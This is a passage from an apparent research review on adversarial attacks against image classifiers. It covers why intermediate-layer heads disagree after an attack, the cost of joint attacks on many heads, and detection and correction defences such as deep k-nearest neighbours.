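This applies to an attack on any layer, so it accounts for both ResNet152 results. It also implies that the layers should disagree less when an attacker adds the other heads' losses to the objective, as in a joint attack.

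Attacking a single head allows the others to disagree with it, but how much they disagree depends on the heads themselves. If two heads had exactly the same weaknesses, an attack on one would also fool the other. In *NEO-KD*, every attack targeted one exit, but attacks transferred more often after self-distillation had trained the exits to agree.

Yun and colleagues found a hint that attacking the output may even increase the mismatch between layers. They trained small networks on clean images to reconstruct the activations of middle layers from the network's final features. A large reconstruction error means that the middle layers and final features don't match as they do on clean images. For 1,000 successfully attacked images, they computed the input gradient for worsening the misclassification and the one for reducing the mismatch. The cosine similarity between the two had a median of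 −0.76 and was negative for 99.8% of the images.

Pushing the output further towards a wrong answer usually made the mismatch larger. If the mismatch had nothing to do with the attack's goal, the cosines should have been close to zero. One would expect this result if the attack moves the final features much more than the middle ones. But the gradients describe only small changes around images that PGD had already altered, so they can't rule out a perturbation further away that fools the output and keeps the layers consistent.

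### Skip connections

In a ResNet, each block adds its result to its input:

h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

Here h_l is the input to block l, and F_l is what the block computes. Over several blocks, this gives

h_L = h_0 + F_0(h_0) + F_1(h_1) + … + F_(L−1)(h_(L−1))

The early activations thus remain one term of the sum. When later blocks add evidence for the wrong class, evidence for the original class may still be present, and a linear head can detect it if it lies in a different direction. Islam and colleagues suggested something similar for ViT-B.

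The difficulty is that a skip connection copies the perturbation as faithfully as the signal. If δ_l is the change in h_l, then

δ_(l+1) = δ_l + F_l(h_l + δ_l) − F_l(h_l)

and the first term carries the change forward in full. Skip connections can therefore explain why evidence for the original class survives an attack on the output, but not why the change that fooled an early head does so little harm later. For that, either the blocks must cancel the change or the later heads must be insensitive to it. Plain copying also holds only within a group of blocks. Where a standard ResNet changes resolution, the skip path contains a learned linear map of its own.

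If skip connections were the main cause, networks without them should behave differently. Yun and colleagues' measurements allow a rough comparison between ResNets, which have skip connections, and VGGs, which don't. Across the three datasets, the largest step's share averages 71% for the ResNets and 70% for the VGGs. The largest growth occurs at corresponding places in both designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but at clearly different places on ImageNet.

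This is weak evidence against a large role for skip connections, because Yun and colleagues measured the size of the changes, not whether a head at each depth still gave the right answer. The two designs also differ in more than their skip connections. A proper test would attack and read every layer in two networks of the same depth, one with skip connections and one without.

### Heads with different sensitive directions

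Heads at different depths may also respond to different changes in the input. Treating each head as linear near the image gives a first-order estimate of how much protection this could provide.

Let m_a and m_b be the margins of heads a and b for an image x, and let g_a and g_b be the gradients of these margins with respect to the pixel values. For a small perturbation,

m_a(x + δ) ≈ m_a(x) + g_a·δ and m_b(x + δ) ≈ m_b(x) + g_b·δ

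An attacker who targets head a wants g_a·δ to be as negative as possible, so the best choice is a fast gradient sign step that lowers m_a:

δ = −ε·sign(g_a)

Substituting this into the two approximations gives the losses in margin:

- Head a loses ε·‖g_a‖₁.
- Head b loses ε·g_b·sign(g_a).

Every pixel change reduces head a's margin. The same change reduces head b's margin where the two heads' gradients have the same sign and increases it where they have opposite signs, so the effects on head b partly cancel.

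To see how far they could cancel, suppose that all entries of both gradients are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. In d dimensions, ‖g_a‖₁ is about d·s·√(2/π), or 0.8·d·s. The sum g_b·sign(g_a) has mean zero and standard deviation s·√d. The typical ratio of head b's loss to head a's is therefore

s·√d / (d·s·√(2/π)) = √(π / 2d)

For a CIFAR image, which has d = 3,072 values, this ratio is 2.3%. The average absolute ratio is slightly lower, at 1/√d, or 1.8%. If both heads start with a margin of 4 and the attack lowers head a's margin by 10, that margin ends at −6. Head b's margin changes by only about 0.2 and is as likely to rise as to fall.

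This calculation is idealised, because the gradients of real heads won't be independent. If their entries have a correlation of ρ, head b loses, on average, a fraction ρ of what head a loses. In the example, a correlation of 0.3 would lower head b's margin from 4 to 1, leaving its answer right, while a correlation of 0.5 would lower it to −1, making its answer wrong. Two heads with partly correlated gradients can therefore still disagree after an attack, so high accuracy at a distant head doesn't imply that its gradient is unrelated to the attacked head's.

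Some correlation is likely because the heads share layers. If head b is deeper than head a, the chain rule gives

g_a = Jᵀu_a and g_b = JᵀKᵀu_b

where J describes how the layers up to head a respond to small changes in the image, and K does the same for the layers between the two heads. Each u is the difference between a head's weights for the true class and for its rival. Both gradients contain J, so directions that the shared layers amplify tend to be prominent in both. When the heads are close together, K covers few layers and the gradients have less room to diverge. This would explain why transfer falls with distance.

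The calculation also suggests why the *NEO-KD* grid is asymmetrical. Head b's loss is proportional to the size of its own gradient, so attacks on other heads easily fool a head with a large gradient and a small margin, but attacks on that head needn't fool the others as often.

Neighbouring pixels often have similar gradients, so the number of independent directions may be far below the 3,072 assumed here. With 100 independent directions, the average ratio would be 10%. The estimate also relies on a linear approximation, and PGD's many steps can carry the image beyond the region where that approximation is accurate.

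Differences in the directions to which layers are sensitive would explain both ResNet152 results, including the one that contradicts the growth explanation, but the support for this is mostly theoretical. The layer-transfer experiments report accuracies but not the angles between the heads' gradients. Computing those angles for every pair of heads and comparing them with the observed transfer would test the idea directly. Determining whether one perturbation could lower many margins at once would require a separate calculation.

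### Fragile features that predict the class

Two general accounts of adversarial examples may explain these sensitive directions, although neither was designed to explain why layers disagree. In the first, Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks use real patterns in the data that predict the class on ordinary images but that a small perturbation can overturn.

In a well-known experiment, researchers altered images so that one network misclassified them, labelled them with the wrong class, and trained a new network on them. A typical training example would look like a dog to a person but be labelled "cat". According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, the new network still learned to classify clean images correctly. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real cats.

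If this account is right and the output relies on a fragile cat pattern, some layer has to compute that pattern. Once a linear head can read the pattern from a layer, the head should learn to use it, because it too is trained only to be accurate on clean images. The target class should then appear in the heads from that layer onwards. In the ResNet152, it appeared only in the last layers. The patterns that the attacks exploited must therefore have become readable very late or carried little weight in the earlier heads, and the account doesn't explain why.

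The early heads are also fragile, since direct attacks reduced their accuracy to zero. The fragile patterns would have to differ between depths to fit both ResNet152 results. Repeating the mislabelling experiment with perturbations aimed at an early head could help test this. If a new network still learned to classify clean images, the early head would also be using real patterns in the data. Comparing what networks learned from early and late perturbations could then show how much the patterns overlap.

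### Features that share neurons

The second account concerns how a network stores features. A layer with d neurons can represent more than d features if it gives each one a direction in the space of activations and lets the directions overlap. This arrangement is called superposition. If feature i has strength a_i and a direction v_i of length 1, the activations are h = Σ a_i v_i. Reading off feature j then gives

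v_j·h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_i·v_j), summed over all i ≠ j

The second term is interference from other features, which is usually small because only a few features are active in an ordinary image. But an attacker can activate many features slightly, with signs chosen so that all the interference adds up. For example, if 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, activating each by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading. With random signs, the typical effect would be only 0.1.

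*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that vulnerability to attack closely followed the number of features per dimension in small artificial networks, but was cautious about extending this to real ones. Gorton and Lewis built on this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and varied the amount of superposition by changing how rarely each feature occurred. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition.

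Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition or measure it directly in real networks, so they used the error of sparse autoencoders as a stand-in. This error was lower for more robust versions of a ResNet18. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes this reliance on indirect measures. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) contradicts the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. After adversarial training, narrow networks represented fewer features, but wide networks represented more.

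*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested the mechanism in more detail. When a toy classifier had as many dimensions as classes, its features didn't overlap, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and the perturbations that PGD found closely matched the ones calculated from the overlaps (cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97).

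The results for image classifiers are less clear-cut. Stevinson and colleagues placed a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. The overlaps between classes predicted the attack's side effects on the other classes well when this layer had 2 dimensions (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly when it had 10 (0.16). Yet accuracy under attack at 2/255 rose only from 11.5% with 2 dimensions to 13.8% with 10, so removing most of the overlap from the last layer barely helped. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary.

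Researchers also disagree about how much real networks mix features. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that much of the classic evidence for mixing had been misread. One well-known neuron responds to both cat faces and car fronts, which Cammarata attributes to a V-shaped contour that both contain. Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neurons in one language model have a single main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that this definition of a single function is too loose, as IBTimes UK reported in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's computation can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. These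 findings weaken the case for heavy mixing within neurons, but features could still overlap in the activations that pass between blocks.

If superposition does cause much of the vulnerability, it could explain why layers disagree. Each layer can arrange its features differently, so a perturbation whose interference adds up at one layer may cancel out at another. Stevinson and colleagues found that attacks transferred between separately trained toy networks 5% of the time when the networks arranged their features differently and 98% of the time when the arrangements were nearly identical. Applying this result to the layers of one network is an extrapolation, because their main experiments examined only the final classification stage.

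Gorton and Lewis argue that an attacker can exploit interference at every layer in turn, with false features at one layer producing more at the next. This fits the sharp rise in active features they found in the last layers under PGD. But, like growth with depth, it implies that false features from an attack on an early head should also spread to later layers. It would fit the ResNet152 results only if the spread depended on the attacker choosing features that later layers pass on.

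In a preliminary experiment, Stevinson and colleagues attacked images until a 12-layer vision transformer misclassified all of them. They then replaced the activations, one layer at a time, with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, which is built from features learned on ordinary images. If the early perturbation had been just noise outside those features, the reconstruction should have removed it and restored the right answer. But at layer 2, accuracy on attacked images rose only from 0% to 2%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 99%. So the change that later causes the error seems to be expressed in the network's ordinary features from almost the beginning. The evidence is not conclusive, because the autoencoder had 49,152 features to describe 768 activations and may be flexible enough to reproduce many small, meaningless changes.

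## Whether one perturbation can fool many layers at once

When an attacker targets one head, distant heads mostly stay correct, but such an attack doesn't search for perturbations that would fool them too. A joint attack searches for these by raising the total loss of several heads.

Suppose two heads have gradients at right angles. A step halfway between the two gradients lowers both heads' margins, each by 71% of what a step of the same size aimed only at that head would achieve. A step about 1.4 times as large therefore lowers both margins by the full amount. The heads can still seem to fail independently, because a step along the first head's gradient doesn't change the second head's margin.

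### The calculation for K heads

The two-head estimate extends to any number of heads. Assume that K heads are equally sensitive, so that the entries of their gradients g_1 to g_K all have mean zero and variance s², and that the gradients of any two heads have the same correlation ρ. The attacker follows the sum of the gradients:

G = g_1 + … + g_K and δ = −ε·sign(G)

As in the two-head case, each head loses a fraction of its dedicated loss equal to the correlation between its own gradient and the one that the attacker follows, which is now G. The correlation needs two quantities:

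- The variance of an entry of G is K·s²·(1 + (K−1)ρ).
- The covariance between an entry of g_i and the same entry of G is s²·(1 + (K−1)ρ).

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the fraction of a dedicated attack's effect that each head suffers:

r = √( (1 + (K−1)ρ) / K )

The attacker needs 1/r times the budget to damage every head as much as a dedicated attack damages one. No other perturbation would do better against the most resistant head, because that head's loss can't exceed the average loss over all heads, and following the sign of G makes that average as large as the budget allows.

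If the gradients are unrelated (ρ = 0), r is 1/√K. With nine heads, the shared perturbation therefore has a third of the effect on each head that a perturbation aimed at that head alone would have. If a perturbation of 1/255 fools one head, about 3/255 fools all nine together, well below the usual limit of 8/255. Fooling fifty-four unrelated heads, about as many as Fort and Lakshminarayanan read from the ResNet152, would take 7.3/255.

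Even with a weak positive correlation, the joint attack needs a much smaller budget. The table gives this budget as a multiple of the budget for one head.

| Number of heads | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 54 | 7.3 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

With any positive correlation ρ, the perturbation size needed to fool every head levels off at 1/√ρ times the size needed for one, however many heads the defender adds. For the same reason, single-head attacks are a poor guide to joint ones. An attack on one head has a fraction ρ of its full effect on the others, while a joint attack of the same size has at least a fraction √ρ of the full effect on every head. For ρ = 0.1, those fractions are 10% and 32%.

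For example, suppose that nine heads each have a margin of 4, that a dedicated attack lowers a margin by 10, and that ρ is 0.1. An attack on one head takes its margin to −6 and leaves the other eight at about 3, so those eight are still right. A joint attack with the same budget lowers every margin by about 4.5, so all nine heads are wrong.

### Why many heads cannot all oppose each other

A defender wants the heads to have opposed gradients, so that lowering one head's margin raises the others'. Two heads can be exactly opposed. For example, if one gives a wrong answer only when a pixel gets brighter and the other only when it gets darker, no perturbation of that pixel fools both.

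This becomes impossible as the number of heads grows. The variance of G can't be negative, so 1 + (K−1)ρ can't be either, which gives

ρ ≥ −1/(K−1)

The lowest possible average correlation between pairs of heads is −1 for two heads, −0.125 for nine and −0.019 for 54.

Even weakly opposed gradients would help the defender. With nine heads, the joint attack needs 3 times the budget for one head when ρ = 0 and 6.7 times when ρ = −0.1. At ρ = −0.125, the gradients cancel, and no small perturbation can lower all nine margins at once. But ordinary training does nothing to produce this cancellation, and the heads' shared layers tend to make the correlations positive.

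Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, derived a more general version of the formula for several tasks that share one network, such as labelling every pixel of a street scene and estimating its depth. They limited the perturbation's Euclidean length instead of its largest entry, which gives the same fraction when the correlations are equal. They saw the result as helping defenders, because attacking more tasks at once weakens the effect on each, and no perturbation could fool all of them if there were infinitely many uncorrelated tasks.

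In their measurements, that benefit soon ran out. As they attacked more pixels of a segmentation network's output together, the joint gradient shrank, but it shrank more slowly when the chosen pixels were close together and their gradients correlated. In another test, they attacked a network's segmentation, depth and image reconstruction at once. Its segmentation score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 45.8 to 16.4. In a network trained and attacked on segmentation alone, the score fell from 44.8 to 15.8. Having to damage two more tasks therefore barely weakened the attack on segmentation.

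### When the heads are not alike

The calculation assumes equal sensitivity, equal correlations and margins that change linearly with the image. Real heads will violate all three assumptions, and some of these violations will help the attacker.

Sensitivity is the easiest to relax. If the gradients are unrelated and head i alone falls at a budget of ε_i, the linear model gives a joint budget of

ε_joint = √(ε_1² + … + ε_K²)

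If eight heads can each be fooled by a perturbation of 1/255 and a ninth needs 6/255, fooling all nine at once would take 6.6/255, so the most resistant head largely determines the size of perturbation needed. To reach this figure, the attacker has to give the ninth head more weight. In a plain sum, its small gradient almost disappears among the other eight, and the perturbation has only 6% of the effect on it that one aimed at that head alone would have. Fooling it would then take about 100/255.

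Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, found the same problem in practice. They looked for a single perturbation to fool four separately trained digit classifiers, with a budget of 0.2 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1. When they weighted the classifiers equally, two of them were right on at most about 1% of the attacked images, but the other two were right on 41% and 35%. All four were wrong on only 48% of images.

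Wang and colleagues then adjusted the weights after every step, giving more weight to the classifiers that were still hard to fool. The two resistant classifiers fell to 7% and 6% accuracy, and all four were wrong on 90% of images. The accuracy of the two easy classifiers rose by less than two percentage points. A defence may therefore look strong against an attack on the plain average of losses only because the attacker chose poor weights. These success rates do not carry over directly to heads that share layers, because the four classifiers were separate networks.

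Unequal correlations often help the attacker as well. Suppose the heads form three groups, roughly like the early, middle and late split that Fort and Lakshminarayanan described. If heads in the same group have identical gradients and the groups are unrelated, all the heads together count as only three. A joint attack then needs 1.7 times the budget for one head, even if each group contains dozens of heads.

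The linear approximation could underestimate or overestimate how well a joint attack works. A joint attack that recomputes its gradients may follow a curved path to a perturbation that the linear calculation misses. It may also get stuck, for instance when following one head's gradient leads to a region where another head's gradient vanishes or reverses.

A joint attack can also be impossible, because the regions where different classifiers fail may not overlap within the budget, as Perdomo and Singer (2019) point out in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*. They prove that finding the best perturbation is then NP-hard in general, even for linear classifiers with two classes, if the number of classifiers grows with the number of input dimensions. This means that no known algorithm solves every such case efficiently.

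This difficulty offers a defender limited reassurance, because it comes from having to choose which classifiers to fool when the attacker cannot fool them all. If some perturbation within the budget fools every linear classifier, gradient descent on a suitable weighted loss can get arbitrarily close to it. Perdomo and Singer use a loss that drops to zero once a classifier is wrong, so the search concentrates on the classifiers that are still right. In their experiments, a perturbation that fooled every classifier often existed.

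### Making one image's activations resemble another's

The K-head calculation treats each head as a separate target, but later layers depend on earlier ones. If an attacker could make layer k's activations identical to those of a different image, every later layer would compute exactly what it computes for that image. Every head from layer k onwards would then give that image's label, without the attacker having to target each one. Fooling just the probe at layer k is much easier, because the activations only have to move far enough in one direction.

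Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, showed how far an attacker can go towards this. They started from a source image I_s and a guide image I_g, usually of unrelated subjects, and searched for an image I that minimizes

‖f_k(I) − f_k(I_g)‖₂², subject to ‖I − I_s‖∞ < 10/255

where f_k is the network up to layer k. The class label plays no part in the search. For most of the experiments, they used CaffeNet, an early convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and chose FC7, the last layer before the class scores.

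Of 100 altered images, 95 received the guide's label and none kept the source's. In other networks, between 97% and 100% received the guide's label. The activations also looked typical of the guide's class. In 71% of CaffeNet pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the training images of that class.

When Sabour and colleagues targeted FC7, the altered image's distance from the guide fell to 12% of the original distance between the source and the guide. When they targeted the second convolutional layer, 66% of the distance remained, and 45% remained even with a perturbation limit of 25/255. Images reconstructed from the lower layers' activations still resembled the source, while those reconstructed from the higher layers resembled the guide. An attacker can therefore replace a late representation almost entirely, but an early one only partly.

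They also compared this attack with one that only changes the label. The table shows how much the set of active units in each layer overlaps with the set for the source image, where 100% means the same units are active.

| Layer | Attack on the label | Attack on the representation |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 94% | 78% |
| Third convolutional | 85% | 60% |
| Fifth convolutional | 70% | 33% |
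| FC7 | 39% | 12% |

The attack on the representation changed every layer, including the first, more than the attack on the label did. Part of the difference may come from the size of the perturbations, because the attack on the label looked for the smallest one that worked. Still, an imperceptible perturbation can clearly change early layers by more than the small amount seen under an attack on the label.

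Sabour and colleagues also repeated the search after replacing the network with its linear approximation around the source image. The resulting images stayed at least 80% of the original distance from the guide, while the search on the actual network reached 50% or less even at the second convolutional layer. A linear calculation can therefore underestimate what an attacker can do, although matching thousands of activations is a different task from lowering a few dozen margins.

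These results are weaker evidence for small images. For some pictures from MNIST and CIFAR-10, Sabour and colleagues had to allow larger perturbations, which left visible traces of the guide. They also did not attach heads to the layers, so they did not measure how many layers' predictions changed. But fooling an early head is easier than copying another image's activations, as the direct attacks on the ResNet152's early probes showed.

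### LAFEAT

In *LAFEAT* (2021), Yu, Gao and Xu used intermediate heads to strengthen attacks on the output. They wanted better tests of defended image classifiers, many of which had high reported accuracy under ordinary PGD.

They froze the defended network and attached a head to each block of layers. Each head averages a block's activations over all positions in the image and applies a linear map, which they trained on ordinary images. The attack then combines the output's logits with those of one head:

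z = w · z_out/σ_out + (1 − w) · z_l/σ_l

Here z_out and z_l are the logits of the output and of the head at layer l, and σ_out and σ_l are their margins. Dividing by the margins keeps the gradients usable when a prediction is very confident, much as the logit ratio in AutoAttack does. The attacker raises the cross-entropy of z in steps that shrink over time, and tries several values of the weight w. If the head is already wrong, w becomes 1 and the attack concentrates on the output. The attack stops as soon as the output is wrong.

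Yu and colleagues tested their attack on 20 defences for CIFAR-10, with perturbation budgets at or very close to 8/255. Their largest search reduced robust accuracy further than AutoAttack did for all 20, by 0.1 to 2.3 percentage points, though the difference was below 0.3 points for most. A smaller search also beat AutoAttack on every defence, using at most 6,000 passes through the network per image compared with AutoAttack's 8,300. When Yu and colleagues added the attack's four main techniques in different orders, adding the intermediate head always improved the attack more than adding any other remaining technique.

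This is evidence that a head and the output often share weaknesses. If their gradients had opposed each other, adding the head should have slowed the attack. But the head may also have helped by providing a usable gradient where the output's was poor. One of the 20 defences kept 78% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD but only 1.4% under AutoAttack, a typical sign of gradient masking.

Yu and colleagues also attacked one intermediate head at a time, without targeting the output. On seven defended networks, these attacks transferred well to the output, sometimes from blocks far from the end. They also showed that attacking the 17th convolutional layer of an undefended network disrupted features throughout it and made the output wrong. By contrast, in the ResNet152, attacks on middle probes mainly harmed middle probes. In the test on the undefended network, they used only airplane images and reported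 no failure rate, so the result shows that damage can spread from the middle of a network but not how often.

LAFEAT is a limited joint attack. It uses one head besides the output and stops using that head once the head misclassifies the input, so its results do not show how many layers one perturbation can fool at once.

### Joint attacks on networks with many exits

Multi-exit networks provide closer evidence, because researchers have attacked all their exits at once. Such a network outputs the prediction of the first exit whose confidence passes a threshold. In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) attacked three of these networks, trained on CIFAR-10 and with 14 to 27 exits each. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.03 of the brightness range, just under 8/255.

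They compared a joint attack on the average loss of all exits with one that targets each exit separately and keeps the perturbation that does the most harm overall. The table gives the percentage of images that each network still classified correctly.

| Network | No attack | Best single-exit attack | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 89 | 27 | 10 |
| ResNet-56 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| MobileNet | 87 | 12 | 3 |

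Under the joint attack, all three networks also exited earlier than they did on clean images. The perturbation must therefore have made fairly early exits both wrong and confident. The later exits might still have been right, because accuracy is measured only at the exit the network used.

Another attack by Hong and colleagues was designed to slow the network down by preventing it from answering early, so it had to keep every early exit below its confidence threshold. It pushed the probabilities at all these exits towards a uniform distribution, in which every class is equally likely. This removed 90% to 100% of the benefit of early exits for the three networks and a fourth, purpose-built design, on two datasets.

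One small perturbation can thus make the predictions of a couple of dozen heads nearly uniform at once. This doesn't show that it can make all of them wrong, because a nearly uniform prediction may still rank the right class first. But the margin of such a prediction is close to zero, so a slightly stronger attack might change the top class.

Joint attacks have a smaller advantage against adversarially trained networks. In *NEO-KD*, an adversarially trained three-exit network averaged 45.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the best single-exit attack and 40.0% under a joint attack. Each exit's accuracy was 5 to 7 percentage points lower under the joint attack. If the exits' gradients already overlap a good deal, an attack on one exit should have much of the effect of a joint attack, which would explain the modest gap.

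A study that repeated the layer pattern on an image classifier also found that an attacker could fool many more layers together.

### The cost of fooling every layer

None of these measurements gives the extra budget needed to fool every layer of an ordinary network. For an image x, let ε_out(x) be the smallest budget that makes the output wrong and ε_all(x) the smallest that makes every head wrong with a single perturbation. The useful number is their ratio:

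R(x) = ε_all(x) / ε_out(x)

If all the heads have the same weaknesses, R is close to 1. For 54 equally sensitive, unrelated heads, it would be about 7.3. If a perturbation of 1/255 fools the output, the joint attack fits within the 8/255 budget at either value of R. If fooling the output takes 3/255, a ratio of 7.3 would put the joint attack far outside the budget. The share of images on which every head is wrong at once is also missing. *NEO-KD* reports accuracy separately for each exit, which doesn't show whether the exits fail on the same images.

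An experimenter could estimate R on the ResNet152 by taking images that every head classifies correctly and running a joint attack with adjustable weights, gradually increasing the perturbation budget. The measured R would probably be too high, because the joint search is harder than the search against the output alone and more likely to miss a small perturbation that works.

The budget for fooling only some of the heads also matters, because an attacker facing a defence that combines predictions needs to change only the combined answer. Zhang and colleagues attacked Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence this way. Recording how many heads are wrong at each budget would show how much larger the budget must be to fool all of them rather than half.

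## Using disagreement between layers to detect or correct an attack

An attack on the ResNet152's output left most of its middle heads correct. Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw two uses for this. A defender can treat the disagreement as a warning that someone has tampered with the image, or use the intermediate predictions to recover the right answer. They call the second use "strictly harder". Researchers had tried both before 2024, and their defences often worked well against attackers who ignored them but much less well against attackers who took them into account.

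### Raising an alarm and recovering the answer

The simplest way to detect an attack is to compare the labels from the intermediate heads with the network's output. If any disagreement raises an alarm, an attacker has to make every head output the same wrong class. This can be harder than beating a majority vote of the same heads, which requires fooling only about half of them.

However, heads also disagree with the output on clean images. If the output is right on 95% of clean images and a head on 80%, they disagree on at least 15%, and all of these are false alarms if a detector flags every disagreement. A practical detector therefore has to measure how unusual an input's activations or neighbours are compared with those of clean images.

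*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) relates the two tasks by treating a detector as a classifier that can also answer "reject". The detector is robust on a clean image x at budget ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. A classifier that resists every perturbation within ε meets this definition without rejecting anything, so correcting an attack can't be easier than detecting it at the same budget.

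Tramèr also proved that anyone with a robust detector at budget ε can build a robust classifier at budget ε/2. Given a possibly altered image x̂, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search for an image within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, and output the label of that image.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2, producing x̂. The search always finds an image, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, and therefore within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so the detector labels it correctly.

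The search is intractable for a deep network, so this isn't a practical way to correct attacks. Tramèr uses it to check whether a detector's reported results are plausible. For example, a detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 implies that a classifier exists with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, where the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at the time. Twelve of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined implied classifiers far more robust than any known.

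Tramèr doubts that unlimited computing power alone would make a classifier that robust, because robustness seems to be limited more by the amount of training data than by computing power, and the construction needs no extra data. Correction is therefore harder than detection at the same budget, but a detector that catches every perturbation would also be a breakthrough. A detector that catches only the attacks in a particular test set is much easier to build.

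### How many alarms are real

A detector's usefulness also depends on how often attacks occur. Let π be the share of inputs that are attacks, d the share of attacks that the detector catches and f the share of clean inputs that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of clean inputs, and one input in 1,000 is an attack. Out of a million inputs, 1,000 are attacks, and the detector catches 950 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 clean inputs, so only 950 of its 10,940 alarms, about 9%, are real.

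Catching every attack would barely raise the share of alarms that are real, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. If one input in ten were an attack, 91% of the original detector's alarms would be real. Many experiments use equal numbers of clean and attacked images, which hides how many alarms would be false when attacks are rare.

In 2025, Yun and colleagues set limits on growth between layers that detected 87.5% of attacks, with a false alarm rate of 3.6%. If one in 1,000 inputs were an attack and the rest were altered harmlessly, about 2% of alarms would be real. That might be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a slower automatic check, but not if a person has to review each one.

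### What the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors against attackers with different amounts of knowledge:

- A zero-knowledge attacker targets the classifier and is unaware of the detector.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters, and so relies on transfer from a substitute.
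- A perfect-knowledge attacker also knows the parameters and can attack the classifier and detector together.

Six of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested were much less effective than their developers had reported, even against attackers who didn't know a detector was in use. Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten when they had full knowledge of the detector. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

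One of the detectors added an "adversarial" class to a digit classifier and trained it on attacked images. It caught 98.5% of attacks by an attacker who didn't know about the detector. An attacker with full knowledge of it succeeded every time, with perturbations only 10% larger on average. On CIFAR-10, the detector had to flag 40% of clean images to catch even 70% of attacks by the unaware attacker. At those rates, if one input in 1,000 were an attack, fewer than one alarm in 500 would be real.

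That detector doesn't compare layers, but many of the defeated detectors relied on statistics of hidden-layer activations, as Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) note in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*. Carlini and Wagner also found that attacking with the most obvious loss function often made a detector look much stronger than it was, so a failed adaptive attack may show only that the tester chose a poor loss.

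### Deep k-nearest neighbours

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) proposed a method that can both flag a possible attack and correct the network's answer. It compares the input's activations at each layer with those of the training images, instead of attaching trained heads. It requires an ordinary trained network, its training set and a calibration set of labelled images not used in training.

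For an input x, the method first finds the k training images whose activations at each layer are most similar to those of x. Papernot and McDaniel used k = 75 and measured similarity by the angle between activation vectors. If Ω_λ is the list of these images' labels at layer λ, the nonconformity of x with a candidate class j is the number of neighbours, over all layers, with a different label:

α(x, j) = Σ_λ (number of labels in Ω_λ other than j)

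The method then compares this number with the nonconformity of each calibration image with its correct label. The support for class j is

p_j(x) = share of calibration images whose nonconformity is at least α(x, j)

It predicts the class with the largest p_j(x) and uses that value as the prediction's credibility. Low credibility means that few clean images have as many neighbours from other classes as the input does.

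For example, suppose that a network has four layers, with 300 neighbours in total, and that an attacker alters a handwritten 6 so that the network outputs 5. In each of the first two layers, 70 neighbours are sixes and 5 are fives. In the last two layers, all the neighbours are fives. The nonconformity is 160 for "6" and 140 for "5", so the method wrongly answers "5". But if only 15 of 750 calibration images have a nonconformity of 140 or more, the credibility of that answer is just 2%, so the method can still flag the image as a possible attack.

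Papernot and McDaniel tested three attacks on the underlying network. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that the network classified correctly, first on its own and then with deep k-nearest neighbours.

| Dataset | Fast gradient sign | Basic iterative method | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 27.1 → 54.9 | 0.7 → 16.8 | 0.7 → 94.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 9.3 → 28.6 | 4.7 → 17.9 | 4.7 → 80.5 |
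| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 12.3 → 22.3 | 6.5 → 13.6 | 3.0 → 74.5 |

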